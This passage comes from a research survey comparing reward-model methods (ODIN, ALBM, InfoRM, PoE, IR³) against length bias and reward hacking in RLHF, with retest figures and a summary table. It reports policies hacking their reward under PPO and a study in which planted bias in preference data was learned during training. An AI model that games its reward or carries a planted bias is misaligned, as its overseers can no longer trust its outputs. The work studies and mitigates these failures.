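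ODIN still improved on the ordinary reward model. When the reward models picked the best of eight answers, ODIN's length-controlled win rate against the SFT model was 71.4% on Qwen, compared with 68.3% for the ordinary model and 72.6% for FiMi-RM. On Gemma, the three figures were 63.5%, 62.9% and 66.7%. When the team instead used the reward models to relabel data for DPO, ODIN's advantage over the ordinary model was under one point on both Qwen and Gemma.

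These results look very different from those of Fu and colleagues, whose ODIN policy broke down completely under PPO. The amount of optimization probably explains most of the difference, since the ODIN policy did well at first. Picking the best of eight answers moves a policy only about 1.2 nats from its starting point (by the standard formula log n − (n − 1)/n), while PPO can move it much further. Zhao and colleagues avoided PPO because it is resource-intensive and sensitive to settings, so they haven't shown that FiMi-RM holds up under it.

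### Letting the prompt decide how long to write

In 2025, Bu, Huo and colleagues proposed adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), based on the idea that the right length for an answer depends on the question. According to Zhao and colleagues, ALBM adds a prompt analyzer that adjusts the reward for each prompt.

The Alibaba team's retest gave mixed results. ALBM's scores had a correlation of 0.560 with length, higher than the ordinary model's, and the policies trained with ALBM wrote longer answers than those trained with any other reward model tested (430 tokens for the SFT policy and 722 for the Instruct policy). But ALBM is supposed to favor length on some prompts, so a single correlation across all prompts is a poor test of it. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval are a fairer test, and ALBM beat Skywork on the SFT policy (5.1% to 3.9%) but lost on the Instruct policy (10.6% to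 13.2%).

### InfoRM as a baseline in 2026

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for repairing a policy after RLHF against five baselines, including InfoRM. The method compares the policy's answers with those of the model it started from and trains a new reward model to explain the difference. It then breaks this reward into features and flags those that are unusually active in known examples of hacking. Retraining without the flagged features reduced hacking and kept the policy's other abilities within 3% of their original level.

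Such a comparison puts InfoRM at a disadvantage, because the repair starts with examples of the hacking it has to remove, while InfoRM has to prevent hacking before anyone has seen it. The two approaches could be combined, using the repair to remove any hacking that InfoRM's bottleneck fails to prevent.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the policy's better answers also contained a planted bias. Only the preferred answer had the bias in 41% of the comparisons, and only the rejected answer had it in 0.1%. During PPO, the share of biased answers peaked at 59% with InfoRM and 100% with weight averaging, but the win rate reached only 64% with InfoRM, compared with over 90% with weight averaging. A bottleneck cannot separate such a bias from quality, so it slowed the learning of both.

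### Mostly English tests

These retests provide little evidence of how the methods work in Chinese, although the Fudan team first noticed the problem partly in a Chinese reward model. The Alibaba team trained its policies on English instructions and compared them mainly on English benchmarks, and Zhao and colleagues used the English HH-RLHF data. HelpSteer3 covers several languages, but the flattery results combine them. A retest in Chinese would need a separate length check, because the judges' preference for long answers varies between languages and models.

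The table lists the main retests of each method. "Alibaba" stands for the team behind DIR.

| Method | Tester | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoE | Alibaba | Scores on RM-Bench | Correlation with length of 0.516, against 0.533 for an ordinary model |
| PoE | Alibaba | PPO on two Llama policies | Answers 2% and 8% shorter than with Skywork, with no clear gain in quality |
| InfoRM | Alibaba | PPO on two Llama policies | Made the SFT policy worse; about level with Skywork on the Instruct policy |
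| InfoRM | Alibaba | Planted flattery | More accurate than an ordinary model in all nine settings |
| ALBM | Alibaba | PPO on two Llama policies | Longest answers; beat Skywork on one policy and lost on the other |
| ODIN | Zhao and colleagues | Best of eight answers, and DPO | Win rate up 0.4 to 3.1 points; choices shifted toward medium length |
| ODIN | Fu and colleagues | PPO tuned to provoke hacking | Win rate of 69.0% at its best checkpoint and 0.0% at the end |
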